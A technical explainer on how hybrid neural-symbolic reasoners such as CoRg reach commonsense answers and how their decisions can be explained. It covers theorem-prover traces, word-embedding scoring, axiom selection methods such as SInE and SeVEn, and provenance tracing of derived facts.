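# Explaining the decisions of systems that combine a neural scorer with a logical reasoner

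## How a hybrid reasoner reaches a decision, and what an explanation must cover

A hybrid reasoner is an AI system in which a neural network and a symbolic deduction engine both contribute to a decision. Researchers call these designs neuro-symbolic or neural-symbolic. The deduction engine, often a theorem prover, derives new statements from given ones by fixed inference rules. The neural network is trained on examples, and in many such systems it works as a scorer, rating how well each candidate answer fits a question. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a survey of the field by Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), describes a division of labour in which the network provides robust learning and the logic provides the explanation.

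Each half has a weakness that the other might make up for. A theorem prover can only use what somebody has written down, and nobody has written down everything a person knows about even an ordinary subject such as ponds. A neural network can handle such gaps, but it returns a number without reasons, and it can do well on a test by relying on irrelevant cues. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg, 2020) describes a system built on the neural network BERT that came close to untrained humans on a test of understanding arguments. Its developers then found that it relied on give-away words, above all "not", and that it did no better than chance on a version of the test without that cue.

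CoRg (Cognitive Reasoning) is a hybrid reasoner for everyday questions, developed jointly by the university in Koblenz and the Harz University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Siebert and Stolzenburg (2019), in *CoRg*, wanted a theorem prover in the system so that it could explain its answers. In 2019 the team had sketched such explanations but not implemented them. CoRg answered correctly only slightly more often than a coin flip would, but its parts are simple, and the team described them in enough detail for an outsider to follow a question through the whole system.

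### The frozen pond

CoRg's main test was the COPA benchmark. Its official page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, lists 1,000 questions, 500 for development and 500 for testing. Every question has a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the one with the more plausible causal link to the premise. Half the questions ask for a cause and half for a result. The position of the right answer is random, so guessing scores 50% on average.

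*Modeling Associative Reasoning Processes* (Schon, Furbach and Ragni, 2022) quotes question 13 in the set, which CoRg's developers used to illustrate their idea of an explanation. The premise is that a pond has frozen over for the winter, and the task is to choose the more likely result, either (1) people skate on the pond or (2) people bring boats to it.

Large language models and children can now answer questions like this easily, but the answer relies on knowledge that the question doesn't state. Schon and colleagues list this missing knowledge: a frozen pond has a solid surface of ice, it is possible to skate on ice, and people don't usually use boats on frozen ponds.

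### From sentences to derived facts

CoRg first turns each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language for things, their properties and the relations between them. A program called KnEWS does the translation. Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2019), in *Using ConceptNet to Teach Common Sense to an Automated Theorem Prover*, show its output for a sentence from another COPA question, "The sun was rising":

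`∃A (sun(A) ∧ ∃B (r1Actor(B,A) ∧ rise(B)))`

In words, some thing A is a sun, some event B is a rising, and A does B. The names `sun`, `rise` and `r1Actor` are predicates. A predicate stands for a property or a relation, and the brackets after it hold the things it applies to. A fact is a predicate applied to particular things. A rule is an if-then formula that holds for everything, such as "if x is a pond, then x is a lake".

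The formula doesn't name the sun. It only states that "there is a thing A". A theorem prover needs a name to work with, so it creates one, such as `sk0`, and writes `sun(sk0)`. Logicians call such a name a Skolem constant. In the pond question, `sK2` is the Skolem constant for the event of freezing over. Readers can't understand these names, so an explanation has to turn them back into phrases like "the freezing".

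KnEWS also guesses which sense of each word the sentence uses. It labels the sense with a number from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms and links specific terms to more general ones. CoRg looks up each sense and converts WordNet's links into rules. For "pond" these include:

`∀x (pond(x) → lake(x))`
`∀x (fishpond(x) → pond(x))`
`∀x (pond(x) ↔ pool(x))`

The prover uses axioms, which are formulas it accepts as given, stating that every pond is a lake, that every fishpond is a pond, and that ponds and pools are the same things. Plenty of people would object to at least two of these, and any explanation that depends on them is crude in the same way. The axioms are also purely taxonomic, so they cover what is a kind of what but not what people do on ponds.

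CoRg adds axioms from Adimen-SUMO, a large ontology (a formal catalogue of concepts with rules about them). Further rules link WordNet senses to the matching symbols in the ontology. Adimen-SUMO is too large for a prover to handle in full, so CoRg passes on only a selection of its axioms for each text.

CoRg runs its prover, Hyper, separately on the premise and each of the two answers, each time with suitable background axioms, and collects whatever Hyper can derive. Like most provers, Hyper would normally take a statement to prove, then assume the opposite and look for a contradiction. But the axioms needed to prove that frozen ponds lead to skating are missing, so no such proof is expected.

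Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020), in *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning*, work through a small case with the sentence "The dog chewed on a bone". Hyper builds a tree, known as a tableau. Each branch collects facts that could all be true together, and the tree splits where a rule leaves more than one possibility open. One branch in the example makes the bone a plant. Another rule forbids anything from being both a bone and a plant, so Hyper closes that branch. The branch that stays open holds the facts of the sentence plus several new ones, among them:

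`eat(c)`, `animal(a)`, `carnivore(a)`, `dog_food(b)`

Here `a` is the dog, `b` is the bone and `c` is the chewing. The reasoner has derived that the chewing is eating, the dog is a carnivore and the bone is dog food. The set of facts on the open branch is a model in the logical sense, not a language model.

Two details affect what an explanation may claim. Hyper often runs out of time, and CoRg then uses the unfinished branch. Schon and colleagues, in the negation paper, call the result a "potential partial model", since with more time Hyper might have found a contradiction and closed the branch. A fact may also come from only one side of a split, so that it holds in one possible case but does not strictly follow from the text. It is therefore safe to write "CoRg derived that the bone is dog food", but "It follows that the bone is dog food" may claim too much.

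The other detail is that an open branch in Hyper holds only positive facts. Given the sentence "I then realized that I was not good at math", KnEWS negates the whole phrase "good at math", so neither "math" nor the derived fact that math is a school subject reaches the open branch. Schon and colleagues counted this kind of negation in 127 of the first 310 examples of the Story Cloze Test, a benchmark of short stories with two possible endings. They replace "not good" with "bad", which they admit is only an approximation. For anyone explaining a decision, a word's absence from the open branch is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the text.

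### From derived facts to an answer

CoRg now has three models, each of which can run to thousands of lines. The neural network doesn't take formulas as input, so a preprocessing step reduces each model to a list of words. It removes brackets, Skolem names, the prefixes that Adimen-SUMO attaches to its symbols, and any symbols that match no entry in the system's dictionary. It also removes duplicates, so `sk3(sk8(bird))` and `sk4(bird)` leave a single "bird". Usually no more than about 100 words remain. For the frozen pond, they include "winter" and "pond".

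This step discards most of what the prover worked out. Schon and colleagues, in the ConceptNet paper, give the example of two facts, `sun(sk0)` and `is_instance(sk0, astronomicalBody)`. The shared name `sk0` shows that the sun is an astronomical body. Without it, only two unconnected words remain. Similarly, "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" would leave the same words. The scorer never receives a rule, a proof step or a statement of who did what, so it is wrong to explain its output as the result of following an argument.

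CoRg then converts each word to a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called a word embedding. It uses a ready-made table, ConceptNet Numberbatch, with 400,000 entries of 300 numbers each. Furbach (2022), in *On Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and Consciousness*, describes word embeddings as a kind of statistical database of which words occur together in a very large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

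The usual measure of likeness between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0 because the vectors are at right angles. Similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Schon (2022), in *Selection Strategies for Commonsense Knowledge*, reports 0.84 for "dog" and "puppy" in Numberbatch and 0.13 for "dog" and "car".

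That ordering is sensible, but a high cosine shows only that two words appear in similar contexts, not that one thing causes another, makes it possible, or rules it out. "Skate" may well lie near "winter" in such a table, and a person who knows about ice will see a reason for that, but the table records only how close the words are.

The scorer takes two inputs, the word vectors of the premise and those of a single answer. For each input, a bidirectional LSTM layer reads the list of vectors forwards and backwards and encodes each word using the words around it. This layer is sensitive to order, so the order in which a logical model's facts are listed could in principle change the score, even though it has no logical meaning. The network then combines the two encodings with a dot product, the multiply-and-add operation in the numerator of the cosine formula, to pick out what they share. Another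 layer turns the result into an encoding of the answer in the context of the question, and the network adds the encoded premise back in. The last layer produces two numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which CoRg treats as the likelihoods that the answer does and does not fit the premise.

For question 13, CoRg runs the network once with skating and once with boats, then picks the answer with the higher likelihood of fitting. Since the likelihoods come from separate runs, they need not add up to 1. For example, skating might get 0.62 and boats 0.58 (invented figures). An explanation then needs to cover why skating scored higher than boats. A list of everything that supported skating would not show this, because nearly all of it may have supported boats as well.

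### Where a fact came from, and why it counted

If CoRg picks skating and somebody asks why, the explanation must cover two separate things: where the system got its facts, and why the scorer rated skating above boats.

Hyper outputs a trace, a record of the formulas it used in its inferences, so one can determine exactly where a derived fact came from by following it back through earlier facts to the axioms and the original sentence. In the frozen pond example, the trace shows, among other things, how the prover got from freezing to cooling.

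The scorer leaves no such record. It reaches its decision through a long series of multiplications and additions on vectors, and the developers count about a million neurons in even the smallest version of the network. Finding out which words affected the score requires other methods, such as measuring similarities or removing words and running the network again.

An explanation of a CoRg decision needs both the facts that influenced the scorer and the derivations of those facts. Schon and colleagues write that the inferences behind the chosen answer's model can serve as an explanation of the answer. These inferences explain how the facts got into that model. But Hyper derives facts about the boats in the same way, and neither derivation records which facts influenced the scorer. A list of influential words is also not enough on its own. If "cooling" raised the score for skating, a reader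 can't tell from the list whether the word came from a sound axiom, a silly one, or a word sense that KnEWS picked by mistake.

The two matters also call for different kinds of method. Some systems are self-explaining, meaning that people can read the part that makes the decision. A small decision tree is the standard example, since anyone can follow its branches from the question to the answer. Other methods explain a finished system that nobody can read directly. CoRg's deduction half is close to self-explaining, while its scorer needs one of these after-the-fact methods. One such method is rule extraction, which produces if-then rules that reproduce what a trained network does. Besold and colleagues make extraction the last stage of a cycle that starts by putting known rules into a network, then lets it learn more from examples, runs it, and reads rules back out. Nobody builds rules into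 CoRg's scorer, so there is less reason to expect tidy ones to come out.

After-the-fact methods can produce an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with the decision. Such an explanation is merely plausible, whereas a faithful one gives what actually produced the decision. For question 13, almost anyone would accept "The pond froze, so its surface was solid ice, and people skate on ice", but this would be false as an account of CoRg in 2019, because the developers could find no axiom in the background knowledge that connected frozen water with winter sports. A faithful explanation might be that the premise's word list contained certain winter words, which raised the score for skating more than the score for boats, though even that would need checking against the network.

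The dull version is still more useful to anyone who has to rely on the system or repair it, because it shows that CoRg had no knowledge of skating on ice, which the pleasant version hides. Similarly, explaining BERT's answers by the merits of each argument would have read well but hidden that the answers depended heavily on the word "not".

### Other ways to join a network to a reasoner

CoRg runs the prover first and the neural network last. Other hybrids use a different order, which changes which part of the decision is hard to explain.

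In one common arrangement, a neural network supplies symbols to a logical reasoner. For example, the network might read two handwritten digits as "3" and "5", which a logical program then adds. The trace of the addition is exact and complete, but the network may have attached unintended meanings to the symbols. When the system still reaches correct answers despite this, the fault is called a reasoning shortcut.

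A network can also supply background knowledge. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) proposes this for a symbolic reasoner whose hand-written knowledge base was too small for most of its task. This increases coverage, but some steps in a trace now end at a statement that a network generated, whereas a trace in CoRg would end at an axiom with a known source.

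In other systems, the neural network works inside the proof. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) describes CORGI, which is a different system from CoRg. It takes commands of the form "if this happens, then do that, because I want such-and-such" and looks for the unstated assumptions that link the action to the goal. While an ordinary prover applies a rule only where the symbols match exactly, CORGI learns vectors for its rules and variables and accepts a match when the vectors are close enough, a technique called soft unification. If it lacks a piece of knowledge, it prompts the user for it. When it succeeds, it returns the proof trace, including the assumptions.

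This approach has an advantage over CoRg for explanation, because the trace shows the network's contribution at the step where it affected the result. A reader can inspect a soft match and reject it. The trace doesn't explain why the two vectors are close together, but this gap is small and its location is known. There was little evidence for the approach at that stage. According to *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, the original CORGI had been tried on only 10 commands from its benchmark, largely because its knowledge base was small.

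Large language models have made another arrangement practical, in which the language model translates the text into logical formulas and a solver, another kind of deduction engine, works out the answer from them. The language model does roughly what KnEWS does in CoRg, but no scorer follows the solver, so the solver's trace covers everything from the formulas to the answer. The trace can't cover the translation. The language model may have misread a sentence or added an assumption that the text doesn't contain, and the solver will reason from the error without detecting it. Readers of such an explanation therefore need to see each formula next to the sentence it is supposed to translate.

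## Choose the background knowledge the deduction engine will see

A trace can only contain axioms that the deduction engine received, and CoRg gives the engine only a selection from the knowledge base. If that selection leaves out an axiom about skating on ice, the trace looks the same as if the knowledge base had never contained the axiom.

A gap in an explanation therefore has three possible causes. The axiom may be missing from the knowledge base, the selection may have left it out, or the engine may have received it but run out of time before using it. Each cause needs a different repair, and the trace alone doesn't show which one applies. It helps to save the list of selected axioms and the selection settings with every decision. Searching for "skate" in the full knowledge base and then in the saved list distinguishes the first two causes.

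A deduction engine can't process an entire large knowledge base. Schon and colleagues translated most of the English part of ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts such as (dog, hasA, fur), into 2.9 million logical axioms, far more than a prover can process. Yet proofs need very few of them. *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (Hoder and Voronkov, 2011) mentions problems with over 3 million axioms from the knowledge base Cyc, and every one of these problems has a proof that uses fewer than 20 axioms. Axiom selection tries to find those few before the prover starts. If it selects too few, the proof is impossible, and if it selects too many, the prover can't process them all.

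### Selecting by shared symbols

Taking every axiom that shares a symbol with the text, then every axiom that shares a symbol with those, and so on, selects too many axioms because some symbols are very common. In Adimen-SUMO, for example, `instance` occurs 4,237 times in 7,432 axioms, so one or two rounds would bring in most of the ontology.

SInE (SUMO Inference Engine), which Hoder devised and many provers now use, lets only the rarer symbols in an axiom bring it in. It works as follows:

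1. For every symbol s, count the axioms that contain it. Call this number occ(s).
2. For every axiom A, find the symbols that may trigger it. A symbol s in A triggers A if occ(s) ≤ t · occ(s′) for every symbol s′ in A. The number t, which is at least 1, is the tolerance.
3. Start from the symbols in the goal, meaning the statement to prove and its assumptions. Select every axiom that one of these symbols triggers.
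4. Add the symbols of the selected axioms to the starting symbols and repeat step 3. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, the recursion depth, or when nothing new turns up.

CoRg has no statement to prove, so it uses the formula for the sentence in place of a goal. At a tolerance of 1, only the rarest symbol in an axiom, or any symbol tied for rarest, can trigger that axiom.

Schon gives an axiom from Adimen-SUMO with the frequencies of its symbols:

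`∀x,y,z ((instance(x,carnivore) ∧ instance(y,eating) ∧ agent(y,x) ∧ patient(y,z)) → instance(z,animal))`

This axiom means that whatever a carnivore eats is an animal. If the published frequencies are counts of axioms, each symbol triggers this axiom once the tolerance reaches that symbol's count divided by 5, the count of the rarest symbol.

| Symbol | Frequency | Lowest tolerance that lets it trigger the axiom |
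|---|---|---|
| carnivore | 5 | 1 |
| eating | 6 | 1.2 |
| animal | 63 | 12.6 |
| agent | 140 | 28 |
| patient | 183 | 36.6 |
| instance | 4,237 | 847.4 |

At the default tolerance of 1, the axiom is selected only if "carnivore" is among the symbols reached so far. At 1.2, reaching "eating" is enough. A text that mentions only animals in general would need a tolerance of 12.6, and Hoder and Voronkov's experiments went no higher than 5.

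To see the effect of recursion depth, suppose that a text is about a dog, that the ontology has an axiom making every dog a carnivore, and that "dog" appears in only 3 axioms. In round one, "dog" triggers that axiom, which adds "carnivore" to the symbols. In round two, "carnivore" triggers the axiom about eating, which the engine never receives if the depth is 1. Leaving that axiom out might do little harm, since if the dog eats bread, it implies that the bread is an animal.

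SInE can also miss an axiom that is plainly needed. Hoder and Voronkov illustrate this with seven axioms about drinks and other substances, and the goal of showing that beer is a liquid. The proof needs three axioms: beer is a beverage, beverages are liquids, and a subclass of a subclass is a subclass. But "beer" occurs in three axioms and "beverage" in only two, so "beer" can't trigger the axiom that links them. "Liquid" also occurs too often to help. SInE therefore selects only the general axiom about subclasses.

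Deleting the axiom that pilsner is a beer lowers the count for "beer" to two, and SInE then selects all three axioms. Raising the tolerance to 1.5 has the same effect. So a true but irrelevant fact about pilsner can make it impossible to explain why beer is a liquid. Updating a knowledge base will probably change some old explanations for no visible reason.

The depth and tolerance settings also strongly affect how many axioms SInE selects. On problems from the SUMO ontology with about 298,000 axioms each, it selected an average of 12 at depth 1 and tolerance 1, 654 at depth 2 and tolerance 5, and almost 108,000 at tolerance 5 with no depth limit.

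SInE is crude but very useful for finding proofs. Hoder and Voronkov tested it in the prover Vampire, which solved 243 of the problems with at least 160,000 atomic formulas. Vampire could solve 138 of those only with SInE and one only without it.

### Letting similar words trigger an axiom

SInE selects axioms without considering what their names mean. Replacing `dog` with `p` throughout the knowledge base and the text would not change its selection. That is reasonable in mathematics, but the names in a commonsense knowledge base are mostly ordinary words, whose meanings can help identify relevant axioms. For a text about a dog, an axiom about puppies is more likely to be useful than one about cars.

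Similarity SInE, which came out of the CoRg project, follows the SInE procedure but adds more triggers. For each axiom, it takes the symbols that SInE would allow as triggers and adds the k words closest to each of them in a word embedding, by cosine similarity. "Predator" could then trigger the axiom about carnivores if it were among the k words closest to "carnivore". For the sentence about the dog and the bone, the selection included axioms on "manducate", a rare word for chewing, because it lies close to "chew". The derived facts include `manducate(c)`, which would puzzle a reader who didn't know how the word got there.

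The method must map the symbols of the knowledge base to the words in the embedding. Adimen-SUMO has `c_SecondarySchool` where Numberbatch has `secondary_school`, so a program strips the prefix, splits the compound and changes the capitals to lowercase. Where this fails, it looks for a synonym in an existing table of links between the ontology and WordNet. Schon found that these steps covered 63.3% of the symbols. A person then chose more synonyms from candidates that a program had found, which raised the coverage to 76.3%.

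A third mapping reached 81.6% by also accepting looser links, from a symbol to a kind or an instance of what it names. For example, the WordNet table links `c_BodyPart` to an elephant's trunk. The embedding has only one vector for "trunk", which also covers tree trunks and luggage, so the words closest to it may have little to do with bodies.

Schon tested the mappings on automatically generated statements that should follow from Adimen-SUMO. For each of two provers, Hyper and E, she drew 1,000 problems at random from those that the prover could not solve in 15 seconds without selection. She then ran the prover on the selected axioms, again for up to 15 seconds, with recursion depths from 1 to 6. The table gives the number of proofs.

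| Selection | Mapping coverage | Similar words (k) | Hyper | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SInE | – | – | 13 | 14 |
| Similarity SInE | 63.3% | 100 | 399 | 84 |
| Similarity SInE | 76.3% | 100 | 538 | 265 |
| Similarity SInE | 81.6%, with loose links | 100 | 163 | 271 |
| Similarity SInE | 76.3% | 50 | 257 | 63 |
| Similarity SInE | 76.3% | 150 | 436 | 276 |

The two provers were tested on different problems, so comparing the columns doesn't show which prover is better. Within each column the gain over SInE is very large, but the problems were chosen because that column's prover had failed on them.

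With the loose links, Hyper lost more than two thirds of its proofs, and its timeouts rose from 434 to 813. Raising k, the number of similar words, from 100 to 150 also hurt Hyper. E lost nothing in either case but gained very little. Schon suggests that k probably has this effect because irrelevant axioms overload Hyper, while E is fast enough to cope with them. A mapping with wider coverage therefore helps only if the added links are good, and the right k depends on the prover.

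In these tests, an overload shows up as a timeout. CoRg would use whatever Hyper had derived before the timeout, so the same overload could go unnoticed and give the scorer a model full of irrelevant facts.

### Giving each axiom a vector

Looking up similar words one at a time can miss connections that appear only when one considers the words together. Schon and colleagues give the example of some snow and a carrot lying next to a sleigh. A person thinks of a melted snowman, but "snowman" isn't among the words closest to "snow", "carrot" or "sleigh", so axioms about snowmen would probably stay out.

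Vector-based selection, which Schon introduced in 2022, does this by comparing whole axioms with the whole goal. It represents an axiom by the average of its symbols' vectors, giving more weight to rare symbols:

idf(s) = log(N / occ(s))

v(A) = Σ idf(s) · f(s) / Σ idf(s)

Here N is the number of axioms in the knowledge base, f(s) is the vector of the word for s, and both sums run over the symbols in A. Idf stands for inverse document frequency, a measure from search engines that gives little weight to words found in most documents. The program computes a vector for the goal in the same way and selects the k axioms whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.

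A plain average would give each of the six symbols in the carnivore axiom a weight of about 17%. With N = 7,432 and the frequencies above, the vector instead reflects what the axiom is about, with "carnivore" weighted at 27%, "eating" at 26%, "animal" at 17%, "agent" and "patient" at about 14% each, and "instance" at only 2%.

An axiom's vector doesn't reflect what the axiom claims. "Everything is an animal and fluffy" has the same vector as "everything is an animal or fluffy", and negation makes no difference either. Schon doesn't regard this as a drawback, because selection only has to match the topic, and the prover still receives the axiom itself. Missing words are a bigger problem. The calculation skips any symbol that has no counterpart in the embedding, and if it skips every symbol in an axiom, the axiom gets no vector and the method can never select it. Under the 76.3% mapping, this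 happened to 49 axioms of Adimen-SUMO, which would be easy to list and check by hand.

Vector-based selection did badly at finding proofs. With Hyper it found about as many as SInE, which found 13, and with E it did worse than SInE. When SInE's selection was added to it, Hyper found more proofs than the two methods did in separate runs, but still far fewer than the 538 found with Similarity SInE. Schon had expected this weakness, because a general axiom, such as the one about subclasses of subclasses, has no topic and so resembles no particular goal.

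The ranking reversed in another test, which used 48 puzzles from research on creativity. Each puzzle gives three words, such as "tulip", "daisy" and "vase", and asks for a word that connects them, here "flower". Schon selected axioms for the three words from about 125,000 ConceptNet facts and checked whether the selection contained the answer. Vector-based selection included the answer for half the puzzles with 5 axioms and for 96% with 100 axioms. SInE included it for 37.5% of the puzzles, with over 2,000 axioms on average. It selected nothing for the tulip puzzle because none of the three words was a symbol in the knowledge base.

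No prover ran in that test, and a selection could pass just because a useless axiom in it contained the right word. Still, the test probably fits CoRg better than the proof counts do, since CoRg needs derived facts that stay close to the subject rather than proofs.

### Steering the search inside the prover

Word similarity can also guide a prover after selection. *Using the Meaning of Symbol Names to Guide First-Order Logic Reasoning* (Schon, 2024) does this with the prover E. E keeps a store of unprocessed clauses (simple formulas in a standard form). At each step it takes one out, combines it with the clauses already processed, and adds any new results to the store. It gives priority to clauses with a low weight, which it computes from the weights of their symbols.

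Schon averages the vectors of the goal's symbols and compares the result with each symbol in the knowledge base. According to her text, a symbol's weight is 1000 minus 1000 times the cosine similarity, so a symbol with a similarity of 0.84 would get a weight of 160, and an unrelated symbol with 0.13 would get 870. The printed formula omits the second factor of 1000 and would give 999.16 and 999.87, which are too close together to have much effect, so the text is the better guide for rebuilding the method. Only the 10 most similar symbols get such a weight, and the rest stay at 1000.

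On 500 problems for which SInE had already selected the axioms, E found about 200 proofs with or without the new weights. But it processed an average of 473 clauses with the weights, compared with 1,104 without any special settings. Some proofs also became shorter, mostly in a smaller test without SInE. Schon left the question of whether the shorter proofs are easier to understand for later work.

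An advantage of this approach for explanation is that it changes only the order of work and removes no axioms. The order still matters if the engine stops at a time limit, because it determines which facts the engine has derived by then.

### Whole sentences and core axioms

Averaging the vectors of an axiom's words loses the axiom's structure. SeVEn (Sentence-based Vector Encoding), introduced by Jakobs and Schon in 2024, instead turns each axiom into an English sentence and uses a language model to convert the whole sentence into a single vector. Their abstract, in KI 2024's *Abstracts of Accepted Papers*, illustrates the aim with a goal about a cow, for which axioms about calves are a better choice than axioms about weapons. *Ontology Text Alignment* (2024) proposes nearly the same steps for finding the axioms relevant to a text, because language models have trouble reading raw axioms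 full of logical operators and web addresses.

Jakobs and Schon also combined the two kinds of selection. SeVEn first picks axioms close in meaning to the goal. SInE then starts from the goal and those axioms and adds the axioms their symbols trigger. In 2025, Bayerkuhnlein, Britz and Wolter repeated the study in *Beyond LLM-Guided Common-Sense Reasoning for Natural Language Understanding*. They drew 1,000 problems at random from the 8,010 generated tests for Adimen-SUMO and ran E for up to 15 seconds on each.

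| Selection | Proofs in 2024 | Proofs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By syntax (SInE) | 29 | 20 |
| By meaning (SeVEn) | 22 | 23 |
| Combined | 120 | 123 |
| Combined, plus core axioms | – | 286 |

The combination found far more proofs than separate runs of the two methods could have found (at most 43 in the replication). Many proofs evidently need some axioms that only SInE selects and others that only SeVEn selects.

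When E found no proof, the selected axioms were often especially close in meaning to the goal, which suggested that the selection was too narrow. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues therefore ran E on all 8,010 tests in its automatic mode, in which it chooses its own settings, and noted the 25 axioms that appeared most often in successful proofs. They added these "core axioms" to every selection, together with a few more that SInE selected by starting from them. With these additions, shown in the last row, the number of proofs more than doubled.

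Word similarity finds axioms on the same topic as a text, but it misses axioms that have no topic, however good the embedding is. For example, one core axiom defines an irreflexive relation as one that never holds between a thing and itself. No text about dogs or ponds is close to that in meaning, but a prover may need the axiom to rule out that something is a part of itself. The simplest remedy is to include a fixed set of general axioms in every selection.

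The size of the gain is less certain. The core axioms came from a set of 8,010 problems that included the 1,000 test problems, so the test wasn't fully independent of the selection. This overlap can hardly account for the whole gain, since there were only 25 core axioms, but a separate set of test problems would have been better. The gain was also smaller with stronger provers. In automatic mode, E went from 395 proofs to 547 when the core axioms were added, and Vampire from 424 to 474. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues point out another bias, that counting successful proofs misses axioms that matter only in proofs nobody has found yet. We can't tell from their 286 and Schon's 538 which method is better, because they didn't test Similarity SInE and her 2022 problems were ones the prover had already failed on.

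All these proof counts come from synthetic problems that a program generated from the ontology, so the knowledge needed for a proof should be there, and selection only has to find it. In the frozen pond example, the necessary axiom was missing, and no selection method can make up for that. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues say it is unclear whether core axioms would help as much with real sentences. CoRg would also have trouble using their method to find its own core axioms, because it has hardly any successful proofs to count. It could instead count how often each axiom appears in Hyper's traces, but nobody has shown that this picks out the right ones.

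For a system like CoRg, a sensible starting point would be a modest number of axioms close in meaning to the text, the axioms SInE adds to them, and a fixed general core. Because CoRg selects axioms separately for each answer, skating might score higher than boats only because its selection was richer. One can check this by giving Hyper the combined axioms of both answers for each answer and rerunning the scorer. If the preference disappears, the explanation has to mention the axiom selection.

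## Trace each derived fact back to its sources

The best time to record where a fact came from is when the deduction engine derives it from its axioms. You can sometimes work out the source afterwards by looking for axioms whose conclusions match the fact, but several may match, and the engine may have used only one of them.

Recording and tracing take four steps:

1. Number every fact that comes from the text, and note its sentence.
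2. Each time the engine adds a fact, store the axiom it applied and the numbers of the facts that met the axiom's conditions. Those facts are the parents of the new one.
3. After the run, choose a fact to explain. Look up its axiom and its parents, then do the same for each parent, until only facts from the text remain.
4. List the facts found on the way so that each one comes after its parents.

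Any fact that step 3 doesn't reach had no part in the derivation, so the explanation can leave it out. In CoRg this removes nearly everything, since a model can have thousands of lines and a derivation may need only three of them. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same steps in a geometry solver. The solver labels each derived relation with its rule and conditions, traces back from the goal to the given conditions, and puts the result in order as a readable solution.

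A fact may hold on only one side of a split in Hyper's tree, so the record for Hyper should also note which side of which split the fact depends on.

### The frozen pond, step by step

For the sentence "The pond froze over for the winter", CoRg's developers published a few lines of Hyper's model and two of the axioms behind them. Without the prefixes that Adimen-SUMO attaches to its symbols, the axioms are:

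A1: `∀x (n1froze(x) → instance(x, Freezing))`

A2: `∀x (instance(x, Freezing) → ∃y (instance(y, Cooling) ∧ subProcess(y, x)))`

A1 turns the word from the sentence into a concept of the ontology. A2 states that every freezing has some cooling as a subprocess. The record for this part of the run would look like this:

| No. | Fact | Axiom | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n1froze(sK2)` | none, from the text | none |
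| 2 | `instance(sK2, Freezing)` | A1 | 1 |
| 3 | `instance(sK5(sK2), Cooling)` | A2 | 2 |
| 4 | `subProcess(sK5(sK2), sK2)` | A2 | 2 |

The name `sK5(sK2)` means "the cooling that goes with event `sK2`". A2 implies only that some cooling exists, so the prover generates a name for it from the name of the freezing event it belongs to, `sK2`. The developers' excerpt doesn't include fact 4, but A2 yields it together with fact 3.

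Suppose "cooling" raised the score for skating. Fact 3 traces back to A2 and fact 2, fact 2 to A1 and fact 1, and fact 1 to the sentence. In plain English, the text reports that something froze over, this counts as freezing, and freezing involves cooling.

Strict pruning would drop fact 4, because fact 3 doesn't depend on it. But fact 4 connects the cooling to the freezing, and without it a reader learns only that some cooling took place. So it is worth keeping any fact that came from the same application of an axiom as the fact being explained and shares a made-up name with it.

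The derivation is correct. It shows where the word "cooling" came from, which is all a trace can do here. It contains nothing about skating.

CoRg removes duplicate words, so the scorer receives "cooling" only once, even if ten facts contain it. An explanation that starts from an influential word therefore needs an index from each word to all the facts that supplied it. CoRg's preprocessing would have to save this index, because it can't be recovered from the word list.

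### One derivation or all of them

Many facts have more than one derivation. CoRg's WordNet axioms state that every pond is a lake and that ponds and pools are the same things. If the text mentions a pond, Hyper can derive directly that it is a lake. It could also derive that the pond is a pool, then that the pool is a pond, and only then that it is a lake. A valid proof can repeat this loop any number of times, so there are infinitely many proofs that the pond is a lake.

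An engine that stores only the first derivation of each fact avoids the problem. Each derived fact then comes from facts that already existed, so tracing it back can't go in circles and must end at the text. This method adds little overhead, and the trace accurately shows what the engine did.

One derivation isn't enough to guide a repair. If someone deletes a silly axiom because it appears in the trace, the engine may still derive the same fact by another route, and the same word will reach the scorer again. To predict whether a deletion will remove a fact, the engine has to store every derivation of that fact, including those it finds after the fact is already known.

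Database researchers have studied such alternatives for decades under the name of provenance. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, give the definitions for Datalog, a language of if-then rules for querying databases:

- A proof tree of a fact has that fact at its root and database facts at its leaves. Every other node follows from the nodes directly below it by one of the rules.
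- The support of a proof tree is the set of facts at its leaves.
- The why-provenance of a fact is the collection of the supports of all its proof trees.

The example has two rules: a source is accessible, and x is accessible if y and z are accessible and the database contains `T(y, z, x)`. The database has five facts. One, `S(a)`, means that a is a source. Three others make b, c and d accessible if a is, and the last makes a accessible if b and c are.

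The facts `S(a)` and `T(a,a,d)` are enough to show that d is accessible, so they form one support. Another proof tree derives b and c from a, then a again from b and c, and finally d. It uses all five facts, which form the second support. Repeating this loop gives infinitely many larger trees but no supports beyond these two. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) uses the same example to point out that proof trees and explanations don't match one to one.

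The support with five facts is a poor explanation, because its tree derives the accessibility of a partly from itself. Calautti and colleagues therefore also consider unambiguous proof trees, an idea from earlier work. Such a tree derives a given fact in the same way wherever it occurs. This rules out the tree with five facts, which derives a from `S(a)` in one place and from b and c in another, so only the sensible support is left.

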